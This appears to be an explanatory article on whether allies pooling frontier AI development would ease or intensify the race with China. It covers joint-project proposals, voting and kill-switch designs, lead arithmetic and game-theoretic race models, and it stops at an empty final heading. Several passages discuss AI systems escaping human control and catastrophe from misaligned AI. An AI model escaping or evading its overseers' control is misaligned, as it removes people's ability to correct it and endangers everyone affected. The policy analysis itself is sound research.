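# Does pooling AI development among allies ease or intensify the AI race?

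## What pooling is, and two races it could affect

In AI policy, pooling means that allied states combine some of the inputs, projects or rules of AI development. It ranges from two governments jointly testing a model to several governments paying for and overseeing a single AI programme. Pooling matters most for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, because those models need more compute (the chips and data centres that train and run them) than most states can afford, and governments expect them to have military uses.

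Proposals to pool AI development usually make a claim about how pooling would affect the AI race, the competition among companies and states to build the most capable systems first. Supporters expect allies who pool to stop competing with one another, pull ahead of everyone else and use the time they gain for safety work. Critics expect pooled resources to speed up AI development and to frighten a rival, above all China, into speeding up too. The two camps often have different competitions in mind, and different ideas of what would happen without pooling.

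### From shared tests to a joint project

One way to rank the forms of pooling is by depth, meaning how much independence each ally gives up.

Shared testing and standards are a shallow form of pooling. Governments compare methods, examine models together and try to agree on what counts as safe enough, while each company keeps building what it was already building. One example is NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), in which the British AI Security Institute and its American counterpart jointly examined how well a Chinese model could carry out cyberattacks.

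Coordinated export controls go a step further. Allies agree to withhold advanced chips, or the machines that make them, from a rival, and each gives up sales to do so. They have to act together because a rival that one ally turns away can otherwise buy from another. The next step is linking supply chains. Advanced chips already pass through several allied countries. Nvidia designs them in the United States, TSMC makes them in Taiwan, and TSMC depends on machines from ASML in the Netherlands. Governments pool when they build on these commercial links by steering investment and promising one another supply, as the US-led Pax Silica arrangement attempts to do.

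Shared compute means data centres that several states fund and use. A joint project, the deepest form of pooling, adds a single development programme. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) sketches a joint project between the United States, its allies and the leading Western companies. His closest model for it is the F-35 fighter programme, in which partner countries pay in at three levels and get technology according to their level, while the United States has first access.

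How deeply allies pool their AI development is a poor guide to how a rival will react. Export controls are fairly shallow, since each ally keeps its own companies and plans, but they are the only form here directly meant to slow someone else down. A testing partnership could be much deeper without setting China back at all. Export controls affect the lead (how far the front-runner is ahead of its nearest competitor) by slowing the rival, while shared compute affects it by speeding up the alliance.

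Who joins a pool matters as much as how deeply its members cooperate. Pooling that includes the United States, home of the leading developers, strengthens the front-runner. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) defines an AI middle power as a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer but can still use its market or its rules to influence how companies deploy their models. If enough middle powers pooled their resources without the United States, they might produce a frontier developer of their own, adding a competitor to the race.

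Belfield describes this as the allies' fallback if Washington shuts them out. They could combine Dutch and East Asian chip-making, British and Canadian researchers, and electricity from Canada, France and Scandinavia. He expects that such a project would slow an American one relative to China, because the allies would withhold inputs the American project needs. He also doubts they would go through with it, since the East Asian members rely on the United States for their defence. Still, states that want only independence could end up shrinking the front-runner's lead in this way.

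### Racing pressure and speed

Racing pressure is the incentive to develop faster, or with less care, because a competitor might get there first. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes developers who wish, "or claim to wish", to slow down and spend more on safety, but who would lose out to competitors that did not. The qualification is fair, since a company has an incentive to blame its haste on competitors.

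Some of the evidence is in writing, though. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage et al., 2025), Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had each adopted a safety policy that let the company relax its safeguards if others relaxed theirs. He adds that outside testers were getting days or weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for many months. Better testing methods might explain part of that change, but he argues that they cannot explain all of it. If they did, companies would be fixing more of the known faults before release, and they were not.

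The pressure depends on how close the competitor is and how bad losing looks. Researchers who build mathematical models of races call the second factor enmity, meaning how much worse a competitor finds losing to a safe winner than winning safely itself. Enmity depends heavily on what competitors believe. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) dispute the view that powerful nations serve their own interest by rushing to artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work). One of their reasons is that the winner may not be able to dominate the losers completely. If they are right, some of the pressure comes from overestimating the prize, and a longer lead is not the only thing that could relieve it.

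Development speed and race pressure are separate, so pooling can increase speed while reducing pressure. Suppose an alliance is 24 months away from a powerful and risky system, its rival is 27 months away, and the alliance's engineers want six months of safety work before switching the system on. With a three-month lead, they can do half the work, or do all of it and come second. If pooling brings the alliance's date forward to month 18 while the rival's stays at 27, the lead grows to nine months. The engineers can then do all six months of safety work, and the system goes live in month 24, when the untested version would have been ready without pooling.

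The result reverses if the rival responds by pooling its own resources and gets there in month 20. The lead is then two months, everyone is moving faster, and the pressure is worse than it was at the start. Slower development doesn't guarantee a comfortable lead either. If a chip shortage delayed the alliance to month 30 and the rival to month 31, the lead would be only one month.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note its authors call rough, likewise argues that faster American development could reduce racing between the United States and China, because a bigger lead would leave more time to pause later. Kreps, a political scientist, goes further in her own chapter, arguing that speed can itself be stabilizing. She sees the danger in the long, uncertain period before AGI, when governments misjudge what their rivals can do, and thinks shortening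 that period would make it safer. Her argument assumes that rivals can see a fair amount of each other's progress, which would be less likely if a joint project had military-grade security.

### The race inside the alliance and the race outside it

The internal race is the competition among developers and states inside the alliance. The external race is between the alliance and a rival outside it, today chiefly China. A pooling arrangement can ease one race while intensifying the other, so whether pooling eases the AI race depends on which race is meant.

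The leading AI developers in December 2026 are American companies, with Chinese ones a few months behind. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three American "frontier champions" (in practice Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) with a changing group of dozens of Chinese developers. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculates that on 3 December the best downloadable Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best public American ones. That comparison covers only released models, and laboratories may have better ones in private. The gap also varies by skill. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that the earlier Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent in the joint British and American test, while top US models averaged 76.2. Still, the three-month lead in the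 example above is about right.

Pooling directly affects the internal race, because if two allied developers merge, neither can beat the other. But Forethought cautions that teams inside one project may keep competing, and that governments could instead reduce rivalry between separate companies by regulating them. It adds that a merger would remove some benefits of competition, since companies point out flaws in each other's systems and publish safety research to look more responsible than their rivals. Shallow pooling doesn't end the internal race, but common standards can limit how much anyone gains by cutting corners.

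Pooling affects the external race through what political scientists call the security dilemma. A state takes steps for its own safety, those steps make another state less safe, and the second state responds, even if neither intends harm. Kreps, following the political scientist Robert Jervis, traces the problem to uncertainty, since governments that cannot tell a defensive measure from an offensive one assume the worst. The two are unusually hard to tell apart in AI because a government can count another's missiles but cannot easily see what is in private code and datasets.

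If five allied governments built a shared data centre, half for medical research and half for testing dangerous models before release, the Chinese government would see a very large number of chips held by states that have also agreed to keep such chips out of China. Belfield thinks an allied project would alarm a rival less than a purely American one, because a leader who had to persuade so many partners could not easily plan a surprise attack in secret. That may be true, but a rival might still find the allied project alarming enough to respond.

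### Four links in the optimistic argument

For pooling to ease the external race by way of a longer lead, four things have to happen.

1. Pooling ends duplication, that is, separate spending by allies on work that one of them could have done for all.
2. The savings enlarge the alliance's lead.
3. The alliance spends that lead on caution, through longer testing, slower release or a pause at a dangerous point.
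4. The rival does not cancel the lead by responding.

Belfield expects a joint project to be clearly ahead, and therefore able to take its time, because the United States and its allies are the main or only producers of the most advanced chips and together have more of the talent. Each step in this argument can fail, however. The first step depends partly on spillover, the share of one developer's research results that benefits others without payment. Where published papers and departing staff already carry results between laboratories, allies have less duplication left to end. Some duplication is also useful, because when two teams try different approaches to the same problem, one may succeed if the other fails.

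Forethought identifies weak points in the other three links. A merged project would probably be more bureaucratic and might innovate less, which would shrink the lead. Politicians who had presented the project to the public as the way to beat China could find it hard to slow down, however large the lead. And China could centralise its own development, try harder to steal the alliance's models, or blockade Taiwan to cut off the chips.

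The argument needs all four links to hold, which is easy to forget when each seems plausible. If each has a 70 per cent chance of holding and they are independent, the whole chain has about a 24 per cent chance. The links are probably not independent, which could make the true figure higher or lower. A bigger lead leaves more time for caution, but it is also what is most likely to provoke a response. The consequences of failure depend on the link. If the first fails, the allies lose some money and perhaps some months, but if the third or fourth fails, they have sped up the race without gaining any extra safety.

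Pooling can ease the internal race directly. Two companies that stop competing with each other have less reason to rush, whether or not their combined lead over China grows.

### Compared with what?

Any verdict on pooling also depends on the baseline, meaning what would happen without it. The baseline could be today's competition among private firms, a project that the United States runs alone, competition among several firms under common and enforced safety rules, or a global project that includes China.

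Belfield ranks an allied project, private firms and a national project on seven properties. He puts the allied project first for avoiding harmful race dynamics, with private firms second and a national project last, but he also puts the allied project last for feasibility. He offers no measurements to support these judgements. Forethought mainly compares centralising with regulated competition. If governments can stop Western firms from cutting corners without a merger, then merging them reduces racing less than it seems to, and it still risks provoking China. Forethought tentatively concludes that centralising would probably do net harm, mostly because it would concentrate so much power in one project. Much of the disagreement between Belfield and Forethought comes from their choice of baseline.

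An American project and an allied one are harder to distinguish than these comparisons suggest. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) considers a US national project that absorbs friendly projects, including foreign ones, and blocks adversaries. Allies would then contribute to the project but might not have a say in it. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) describes a US choice between seeking unilateral advantage through a US-led project and pursuing a system of control that includes China. Compared with the second option, an allied project that excludes China looks like another way of racing.

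A global project is the only baseline that would also cover the external race. According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, it would let the participants decide together how much to spend on safety and how much on capability. It would also require coordination between states on a perhaps unprecedented scale, and if it succeeded, the project could itself become powerful relative to any single member.

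The baselines also change. In *Beyond the AI arms race*, Turbov (2026) examines 1,041 policy documents from international bodies as different as NATO, the African Union and the G20, and finds that these bodies reached similar priorities for governing AI without negotiating them. He concludes that talk of a two-player race hides a good deal of cooperation. The priorities he lists include accountability for automated decisions, data protection and help for workers, and none of them has much effect on how fast anyone trains a frontier model. Common rules of this sort might have emerged without an agreement among allies, but a shared data centre is much less likely to.

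## The arguments for and against a joint allied project

Belfield's case for a joint project starts with the cost of training AI. Writing in 2024, he expected that by 2030 the largest training runs could use ten thousand times as much computation as GPT-4 had. The data centre for one such run would need tens of millions of top-end chips and as much electricity as a city of a million people, and it would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. That rules out universities and start-ups, leaving the largest technology companies, a single government, or the United States together with its allies and the leading Western companies.

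His full ranking of these three runs from 1 for the best to 3 for the worst.

| Property | Private companies | One national project | US-led allied project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate (people widely accept it as fair) | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure against theft | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe (no deployment before thorough testing) | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Non-adversarial (no harmful race dynamics) | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful (unlikely to provoke conflict) | 2 | 3 | 1 |
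| Hard to misuse | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The allied project ranks best on five of the seven, but the ranks don't show how large the differences are. An allied project that was slightly safer than a private one and almost impossible to set up would get the same ranks as one that was far safer and only a little harder to set up.

Several of the arguments for a joint project depend on the allies having some control over it, and Belfield doesn't expect them to have much. He considers decisions by consensus, by one vote per state and by votes in proportion to each state's financial contribution, and thinks all three could lead to gridlock or to the United States being outvoted. He expects the United States to make the decisions and to notify or consult the allies, who would keep the right to complain or leave. The data centres would be on American soil, guarded by American security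 services.

This weakens his argument that allies would make a surprise attack harder to plan. If the finished model were in an American data centre, the president might not need to persuade the allies before attacking, and they could only leave the project afterwards.

His other argument about reassurance is stronger. A joint project has to tell its members when a training run will start, how long it will last and how much compute it will use, and give them risk assessments and test results. The members could share redacted versions of some of this with a rival to show that nobody was hiding a large training run. A national project has no such paperwork to share. But secrecy would limit how much the members could hand over, and Belfield himself blames secrecy for some of the Cold War panics that drove arms racing, such as the American fear of a "missile gap".

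In Belfield's plan, the governments first agree on a pilot project, buy the next generation of chips for it and train a leading model. If that works, they repeat it on a larger scale every year or two. They only then absorb the remaining private and national projects, by having chipmakers sell their newest chips to the joint project first, or even exclusively. Agreements with adversaries are the last stage.

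Until the private projects join it, a joint project gives the alliance one more frontier developer, although Belfield wants the pilot to work with the companies instead of competing with them. China would also watch the project grow for years before anyone offered it an agreement.

Belfield argues that a rival such as China would have three options in those years. It could accept American dominance, make an agreement, or turn to coercion, from sanctions and espionage to blockades and strikes. This list assumes that the rival cannot win a race. A rival that is three months behind may think it can, and continuing to race is then an obvious fourth option.

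### An attempt to bind the United States

In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill tries to give the allies more than a right to leave. He calls the note work in progress and expects many details to be wrong, but he includes a draft treaty, so readers can check how the rules would work.

MacAskill's model is Intelsat, the international satellite consortium. The founders would be the Five Eyes intelligence partners (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and four countries that the chip industry depends on: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. He leaves out Taiwan, even though the chipmaker TSMC is based there, to make it easier for China to join later as an ordinary member.

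The project allocates votes by equity. The United States gets 52 per cent of the equity, and the other eight founders share 15 per cent. Another 10 per cent goes to all countries that obey the project's rules on training, and governments and companies can buy the remaining 23 per cent, though companies get no vote. Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or which values to train into it, need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders.

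How much that restrains the United States depends on whether the two-thirds threshold applies to all equity or only to voting shares. The founders together hold 67 per cent of all equity, barely over the threshold, so a single dissenting ally could block a deployment unless other members voted for it. But if companies bought the whole 23 per cent and only voting shares counted, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5 per cent, and could meet the threshold alone. The only remaining check would be the requirement that the founders consent, which MacAskill includes in his summary of the plan but not in the voting clause of his draft treaty.

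He does add physical safeguards. Half the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches. If engineers can make it work, the project would also encrypt the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could run the model unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. These measures fill the gap in Belfield's surprise-attack argument. They might also reassure China somewhat, although every government holding a key would be an American partner.

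Members would also promise to stop frontier training outside the project. The draft sets the limit at 10^27 computing operations, about fifty times what GPT-4 took, and anyone who wanted to exceed it would need the project's approval and have to accept oversight. This would end the internal race by law, whereas Belfield's plan would let companies carry on if they could find the chips.

To ease the race with countries outside the project, MacAskill proposes offering those that stop frontier training a share of the project's profits, paid access to its models, and a promise that members will not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that keep training would lose all AI-related trade with the members.

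Under that offer, China would receive a little under 1 per cent of the project. Half of the reserved 10 per cent is split equally among countries and half by population, and China has about 17 per cent of the world's people. In exchange, it would give up frontier development to an organisation in which the United States holds the majority. China could buy more equity, and Beijing might value the sovereignty promise more than the profits, but only if it believed the promise. MacAskill concedes that his project is less likely to include China than one led by the United Nations would be, and that this could lead to racing or conflict.

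He also wants the project to pay for training runs three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, and accepts that this would bring AGI forward. He would "gladly trade" an earlier date for more control over development, including the ability to stop and start. He thinks even a pause of a few months could be hugely valuable when AI is rapidly improving AI.

The trade is bad if the project never pauses. Pausing a training run is not on the draft's list of major decisions, so the American majority would decide it by default. A safety policy, which needs two-thirds of the votes, could set conditions for a pause in advance. Without such a policy, an ally that wanted more testing would have to persuade the United States or use the kill switch.

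### Whether pooling would lengthen the lead

Both plans need the alliance to pull further ahead. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examine that assumption in Forethought's earlier note on a single Western project, which is mostly about merging American developers. They accept that putting all Western compute in one place should lengthen the lead, but several of the costs and responses they list could shorten it again. Some of these fit into one line of arithmetic:

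new lead = old lead + months saved by pooling − months lost to bureaucracy − months the rival gains by responding

In an example with invented but plausible numbers, an alliance starts three months ahead of its rival. If pooling saves the alliance six months, bureaucracy delays it by two, and the rival gains two by responding, the alliance's lead grows to five months. If bureaucracy instead delays it by four months and the rival gains three, the lead shrinks to two months and both sides are moving faster than before.

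Theft can also cancel a lead, because a rival that steals the leading model catches up at once. If China had a 20 per cent chance of stealing the best Western model before pooling, the three-month lead would average 2.4 months. If pooling created a single, more valuable target and raised that chance to 50 per cent, the new five-month lead would average 2.5 months, a gain of only 0.1 months.

It is unclear whether merging projects would make theft more likely. Hadshar and Davidson think a single project would be harder to steal from, because it would have government-grade protection and fewer separate systems to defend. But China would try harder, and might attack earlier, before the defences were ready. A very large project would also have more staff and buildings to protect. They suspect that merging would do more to keep models away from weaker thieves than from China. The American government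 could also require better security at several companies without merging them.

Better security reduces the risk of theft but adds to the months lost to bureaucracy. When Belfield was writing, no AI company met the third of RAND's five levels of protection for model weights, and stopping a determined state requires the fourth or fifth. He warns that the measures needed for the highest levels, such as intrusive vetting and work in windowless rooms without personal devices, would probably hurt recruitment and slow research.

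There could be many of those months, because a joint project needs agreement on budgets, sites, suppliers and secrecy rules. The F-35, Belfield's closest model, is notorious for overruns. Bad management would also slow progress more if there were only one project. When several companies compete, the best-run one sets the pace, and a badly run one falls behind without holding up the others.

Some people might welcome a slower project, given how fast AI is moving. But a slower alliance would have a shorter lead in the external race, and so face more pressure, unless its rival slowed down too, which it might. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) says that Chinese developers stay close partly through distillation, or training their own models on the outputs of American ones. If distillation accounts for much of their progress, an alliance that released models later and guarded them better would also delay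 them.

Hadshar and Davidson also consider the risks of a Taiwan blockade and of political resistance to a pause, and find the effect on the external race unclear. Their best guess is that the race would intensify, because China would speed up and put more effort into theft.

They are more confident that merging would reduce the internal race, though perhaps not by much if the alternative is well-regulated competition. They say they would change their minds if China had too few chips to speed up much, if the merger went surprisingly smoothly, or if regulation failed to hold the Western companies back. They also think the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement matters more than the choice between one project and several.

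### The entente and the problem of control

A more basic objection is that no lead, however large, would help, because nobody knows how to control the AI that the winner would build.

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who works on AI safety, makes this complaint against Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. In 2024 Amodei proposed an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would secure its chip supply, scale up AI quickly and keep key equipment from its adversaries. The coalition would use military superiority to pressure its adversaries and offer them a share in AI's benefits, until they found it better to stop competing. It would not necessarily have a joint project, but it would pool supply chains and export controls in pursuit of the same clear lead.

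Tegmark (2024) responds to the plan in *The Hopium Wars*. He argues that if the West races, China almost certainly will too, and both will cut corners to win. He thinks AGI will probably arrive before anyone has worked out how to control it, in which case whoever builds it first loses control along with everyone else. He calls this a suicide race rather than an arms race, because the winner of an arms race at least ends up better off than the loser.

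The dispute is largely about how long the control problem will take to solve. Anthropic thinks the United States and its allies may be able to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months, which is four to eight times the gap that Raschka calculated for December 2026. If engineers need an extra year to make a powerful system safe, that lead is long enough, provided the alliance uses the time for that work. Tegmark is prepared to wait another couple of decades. No proposed lead is that long, so if he is right about the time needed, only an agreement that includes China would provide enough of it.

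Anthropic would secure most of the American lead it wants by slowing China, through tighter export controls and action against distillation. It argues that a close race would push companies to release models without proper precautions and make governments reluctant to regulate. It also expects talks with Chinese experts on safety to go best when America is far ahead. That last claim is doubtful, because a government that is far behind may welcome an agreement but may also refuse one that would keep it behind permanently. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in this policy, since it competes with the Chinese developers it wants governments to hold back.

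Tegmark's alternative is for every country to adopt safety standards for AI out of self-interest, as they have for medicines and aircraft. Companies could sell "tool AI", systems that people can control and use for specific goals, but would have to hold back AGI until they could show quantitatively that it was safe. But if Chinese leaders can see that uncontrolled AGI would be a disaster for them, they have little reason to race even if the West does. If they can't see it, they are unlikely to adopt the standards. Tegmark's case is strongest if they are unsure and would gamble on AGI if they saw the West doing so. Western restraint could then matter a great deal, though it would not guarantee that China would hold back too.

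Another argument for merging projects does not depend on having a lead. Every project that builds AGI adds another chance of something going badly wrong. If each project has an independent 5 per cent chance of losing control, the chance that at least one of three does so is about 14 per cent. If Tegmark is right that the chance for each is more like 90 per cent, merging three projects into one only lowers the total from 99.9 per cent to 90. The chances are also unlikely to be independent, since companies use similar methods and may share the same blind spots. A Western merger would also not reduce the number of projects in China.

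Amodei's plan has changed since 2024. In June 2026, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* described a coalition of sovereign states that would share chips and chipmaking equipment, deny them to adversaries, and coordinate their rules on biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks. Scaling quickly is no longer among the coalition's listed principles, and testing before release is now prominent. In September, Amodei (2026) called for slower improvement in capabilities in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which moved him some way towards Tegmark on speed, though he still wants to keep the American lead.

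Amodei has changed his position less on how the coalition would look from outside. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* criticises his earlier essay for leaving out the security dilemma. The June plan leaves membership open, and he hopes the whole world will eventually join. But members must reject AI-powered repression, so the Chinese Communist Party could join only by changing how it governs. Meanwhile, the coalition would try to make staying outside less and less attractive. It is hard to see how Beijing could regard that as purely defensive.

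### A project without the United States

America's allies could also pool their resources without the United States. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, makes the economic case for this. Training a model is a large one-time cost, like writing a book, while running it is like printing copies. Countries could share the cost of training and then each run the model themselves. They would avoid both depending on American or Chinese systems and bearing the cost of going without.

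The essay's figures are less encouraging than its argument. American firms control nearly three-quarters of the world's AI compute and China has 15 per cent, which leaves roughly a tenth for everyone else. By the essay's count, 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries outside the United States and China. But that total includes people born in Toronto or Paris who now work in California, and the project could recruit them only if they were willing to leave.

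Europe plans five "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. Together they might hold half a million chips, but Belfield expected a leading training run to need tens of millions by 2030, though newer chips are more powerful than the ones he was counting.

The chips would also be in different countries. The essay suggests federated learning, in which each centre trains on its own data and shares only the results, so no government has to send sensitive data abroad. Belfield cites an experiment in which a small model took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long to train this way. Techniques may have improved since, but a project that starts with a tenth of the world's compute can't easily spare half of it.

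European governments are going ahead anyway. According to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*, they have agreed on a public-private laboratory with over €1 billion in initial funding, which should start work in the second quarter of 2027. The OECD essay puts the cost of training a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars today and several billion soon, so the initial funding is enough for one or two serious attempts at training one.

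At its present size, a project like this would probably neither restrain the leader nor add another competitor to the race. A European laboratory far behind Anthropic and OpenAI gives them no new reason to hurry. If it got close, it would add pressure like any other competitor. The essay suggests that the partners could concentrate on reliability and on systems that governments can trust with sensitive work, without trying to match every result at the frontier. That would keep them out of the race but leave them with less bargaining power.

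MacAskill sees the threat of an "Airbus for AGI" as a way for allies to bargain for a place in a joint project with the United States. He imagines them threatening to race faster with less care, withhold lithography machines, or even sell model weights to China. The allies would be threatening to intensify the race in order to join a project meant to ease it. This would do no harm if Washington gave in quickly, but if it refused, the allies would have to back down or become another competitor. Such threats also work best when the allies are close to the frontier, which is when carrying them out would do the most damage.

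Middle powers could instead seek influence in ways that don't require training a frontier model. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a call for grant proposals, points to their place in the chip supply chain and to their possible roles as independent testers and as neutral verifiers of agreements between the great powers. Verification would address the external race directly if China accepted the verifiers as neutral, but it may be reluctant to accept a country that has agreed to deny it chips. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) similarly argues that no middle power can match the United States or China alone, but that together they can keep some control over their own technology.

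### The facts in dispute

Much of the disagreement is about facts, and some of these are becoming easier to check, such as whether private companies can keep paying for AI development. Belfield thought that training might come to cost more than even the largest firms could afford, which would give the United States a reason to want allied money. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?* puts the AI investments that American technology companies announced in a single year at more than $300 billion. At that rate, the United States doesn't yet need its allies' money. It still needs the chips and chipmaking machines they produce, but it can buy those without a joint project.

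How much China could speed up is also uncertain. Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei produces 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. If that is right, China could run short of chips even if Beijing ordered every Chinese developer to work together, and Hadshar and Davidson's best guess would be too pessimistic. But China's compute is spread over dozens of developers, whereas three companies dominate in America, so China could gain more from pooling its chips than the alliance would.

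The case for a joint project also depends on whether governments could restrain Western companies without merging them. Hadshar and Davidson call such restraint "pretty feasible", though they admit that good regulation is hard in such a young field. Since the leading Western developers are all American, the US government could do it alone, and a treaty among nine governments would add little. An allied project would make more sense if several allied countries had frontier developers, because each government would then worry that strict rules at home helped competitors in the other countries.

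Another disagreement is over how much the winner would gain. Amodei compares a country three years behind in AI to an army of medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the winner could dominate the losers completely. Even if Amodei is right about a three-year lead, a shorter one may bring a much smaller advantage. Anthropic thinks the longest possible lead is two years, and the measured lead is about three months.

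Finally, they disagree about how likely AI is to escape control. Hadshar and Davidson put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 per cent, so it makes sense for them to worry more about the power that a single project would concentrate. Tegmark regards loss of control as the default outcome, so for him the number of Western projects matters much less than whether anyone builds AGI at all.

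## Models of races in which speed costs safety

Economists and AI researchers have built mathematical models of the AI race, most of which assume that precautions slow a developer down. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses the common term for this burden, the "alignment tax", and describes it as requiring both computing and time. The assumption simplifies matters, since some safety work also makes a product more useful. But if precautions didn't slow developers at all, none would need a lead in order to be careful.

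None of these models contains a coalition, meaning allies who combine their work but keep separate interests. Economists have modelled contests between alliances, but those models leave out the risk of disaster. To apply the race models to pooling, we have to treat the allies as a single competitor, so the models are a better guide to a joint project than to joint testing or shared data centres.

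### Lead divided by enmity

Many later models build on *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016). In its model, several teams race to build the first AI. Each team has a capability, a number for how good it is at building AI, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins.

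The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster, which hurts every team equally. The losers' safety levels don't matter, because only the winner's AI gets built.

A team's payoff is 1 if it builds a successful AI and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team succeeds, the payoff is 1 minus its own enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins as long as there is no disaster, while a team with an enmity of 1 finds a competitor's safe success as bad as a disaster.

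Suppose that every team knows every other team's capability. The leader picks a safety level, which we can call s. To overtake, the runner-up has to make up the whole of the leader's lead by dropping precautions, so it needs a safety level just below s − lead. It has two options:

- Overtake, for a payoff of about s − lead, the chance that its own AI works.
- Stay behind, for a payoff of s × (1 − enmity), the chance that the leader's AI works times the value of coming second.

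Overtaking pays if s − lead is greater than s × (1 − enmity), which simplifies to s being greater than lead ÷ enmity. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without tempting the runner-up, so it settles at:

leader's safety = lead ÷ enmity, or 1 if that is smaller

This matches Armstrong and colleagues' result. If the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5 instead, the runner-up would get a payoff of 0.3 from overtaking and only 0.25 from staying behind, so it would cut its precautions and win.

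Halving enmity therefore raises safety as much as doubling the lead, which favours sharing the winnings. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the same model to clauses that would commit companies to sharing extreme profits. MacAskill's proposal to offer a stake to countries that stop frontier training could work the same way. With a lead of 0.4, cutting the rival's enmity from 1 to 0.8 would raise the leader's safety from 0.4 to 0.5.

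The model assumes the third link in the optimistic argument for pooling, that the alliance uses its lead to be more cautious. In the model, the leader gains nothing by finishing early, so it has no other use for a lead. A real company earns money from every month it is ahead, and a government may want the military advantage.

### A merger between two allies

These numbers are invented to illustrate the formula. A and B are allied developers with capabilities of 1.0 and 0.9, and their rival, C, has a capability of 0.6. Enmity between each pair is 1. A leads B by 0.1, so A's safety is 0.1 and the chance of disaster is 90 per cent.

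If A and B merge without becoming more capable than A was, their nearest competitor is C, and their lead and safety level are both 0.4. The chance of disaster falls to 60 per cent. The merged team's score is also lower than A's was (0.6 instead of 0.9), because the team uses its larger lead to take more precautions. If nothing else changes, a merger in this model slows AI down.

The benefit disappears if A and B were already on good terms. Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but they mention different levels as a possible refinement, and the same reasoning works for each follower separately. Suppose the enmity between A and B is only 0.2. B is content to stay behind as long as A's safety is no higher than 0.1 ÷ 0.2, or 0.5. C's limit is lower, at 0.4 ÷ 1, or 0.4, so A chooses 0.4 whether or not it merges with B. With these capabilities, merging helps only if the enmity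 between A and B is above 0.25.

We don't know how much enmity there is between, say, Anthropic and OpenAI. They compete hard for the same customers, but many people at each company would presumably prefer a safe win by the other to a disaster.

C may also react to the merger by becoming more capable or more hostile. The table gives the leader's safety before and after A and B merge.

| Enmity and C's reaction | Before | After |
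|---|---|---|
| All enmities 1; C does nothing | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| All enmities 1; C improves from 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| A and B's enmity 0.2, C's 1; C does nothing | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| A and B's enmity 0.2, C's 1; C improves from 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| A and B's enmity 0.2; C's enmity rises from 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

When C improves to 0.8, the merged team's safety is 0.2 in both cases. That is twice as safe as not merging if A and B were hostile before, but half as safe if they were friendly. People who disagree about whether pooling is dangerous may therefore agree on what China would do and differ only on how fiercely the Western companies were already competing.

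In the last row, nobody's capability changes. C starts out less hostile, with an enmity of 0.5, so A's safety before the merger is 0.5, limited by B. If C's attitude stayed the same, merging would raise safety to 0.8. But if the merger persuades C that the allies mean to dominate it, C's enmity rises to 1 and safety falls to 0.4. More hostility would not lower safety further in this model, because C can't go below zero precautions and the leader can always maintain a safety level equal to its lead.

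Pooling among followers can also reduce safety. Suppose the leader has a capability of 1.0, two middle-power projects have capabilities of 0.7 and 0.6, and all enmities are 1. The leader's safety is then 0.3. A merger of the two projects lowers it to 0.1 if they reach 0.9, but doesn't change it if they stay at 0.7.

For A and B, the break-even condition is that pooling makes the leader safer if

(A's old lead over C + the alliance's gain − C's gain) ÷ C's new enmity > A's safety before pooling

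and the old safety is below 1. The gains are in capability, and the alliance's gain can be negative if a joint project is badly run. A's safety before pooling is the smallest of three numbers: 1, A's lead over B divided by B's enmity, and A's lead over C divided by C's enmity.

If all enmities are 1, C can gain up to 0.3 more than the alliance does before the merger does any harm. If C was already the one limiting A's safety, the alliance has to gain more than C does for the merger to help. It has to gain more still if C becomes more hostile, because a 25 per cent rise in C's enmity cancels a 25 per cent rise in the lead.

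### What happens with fewer competitors

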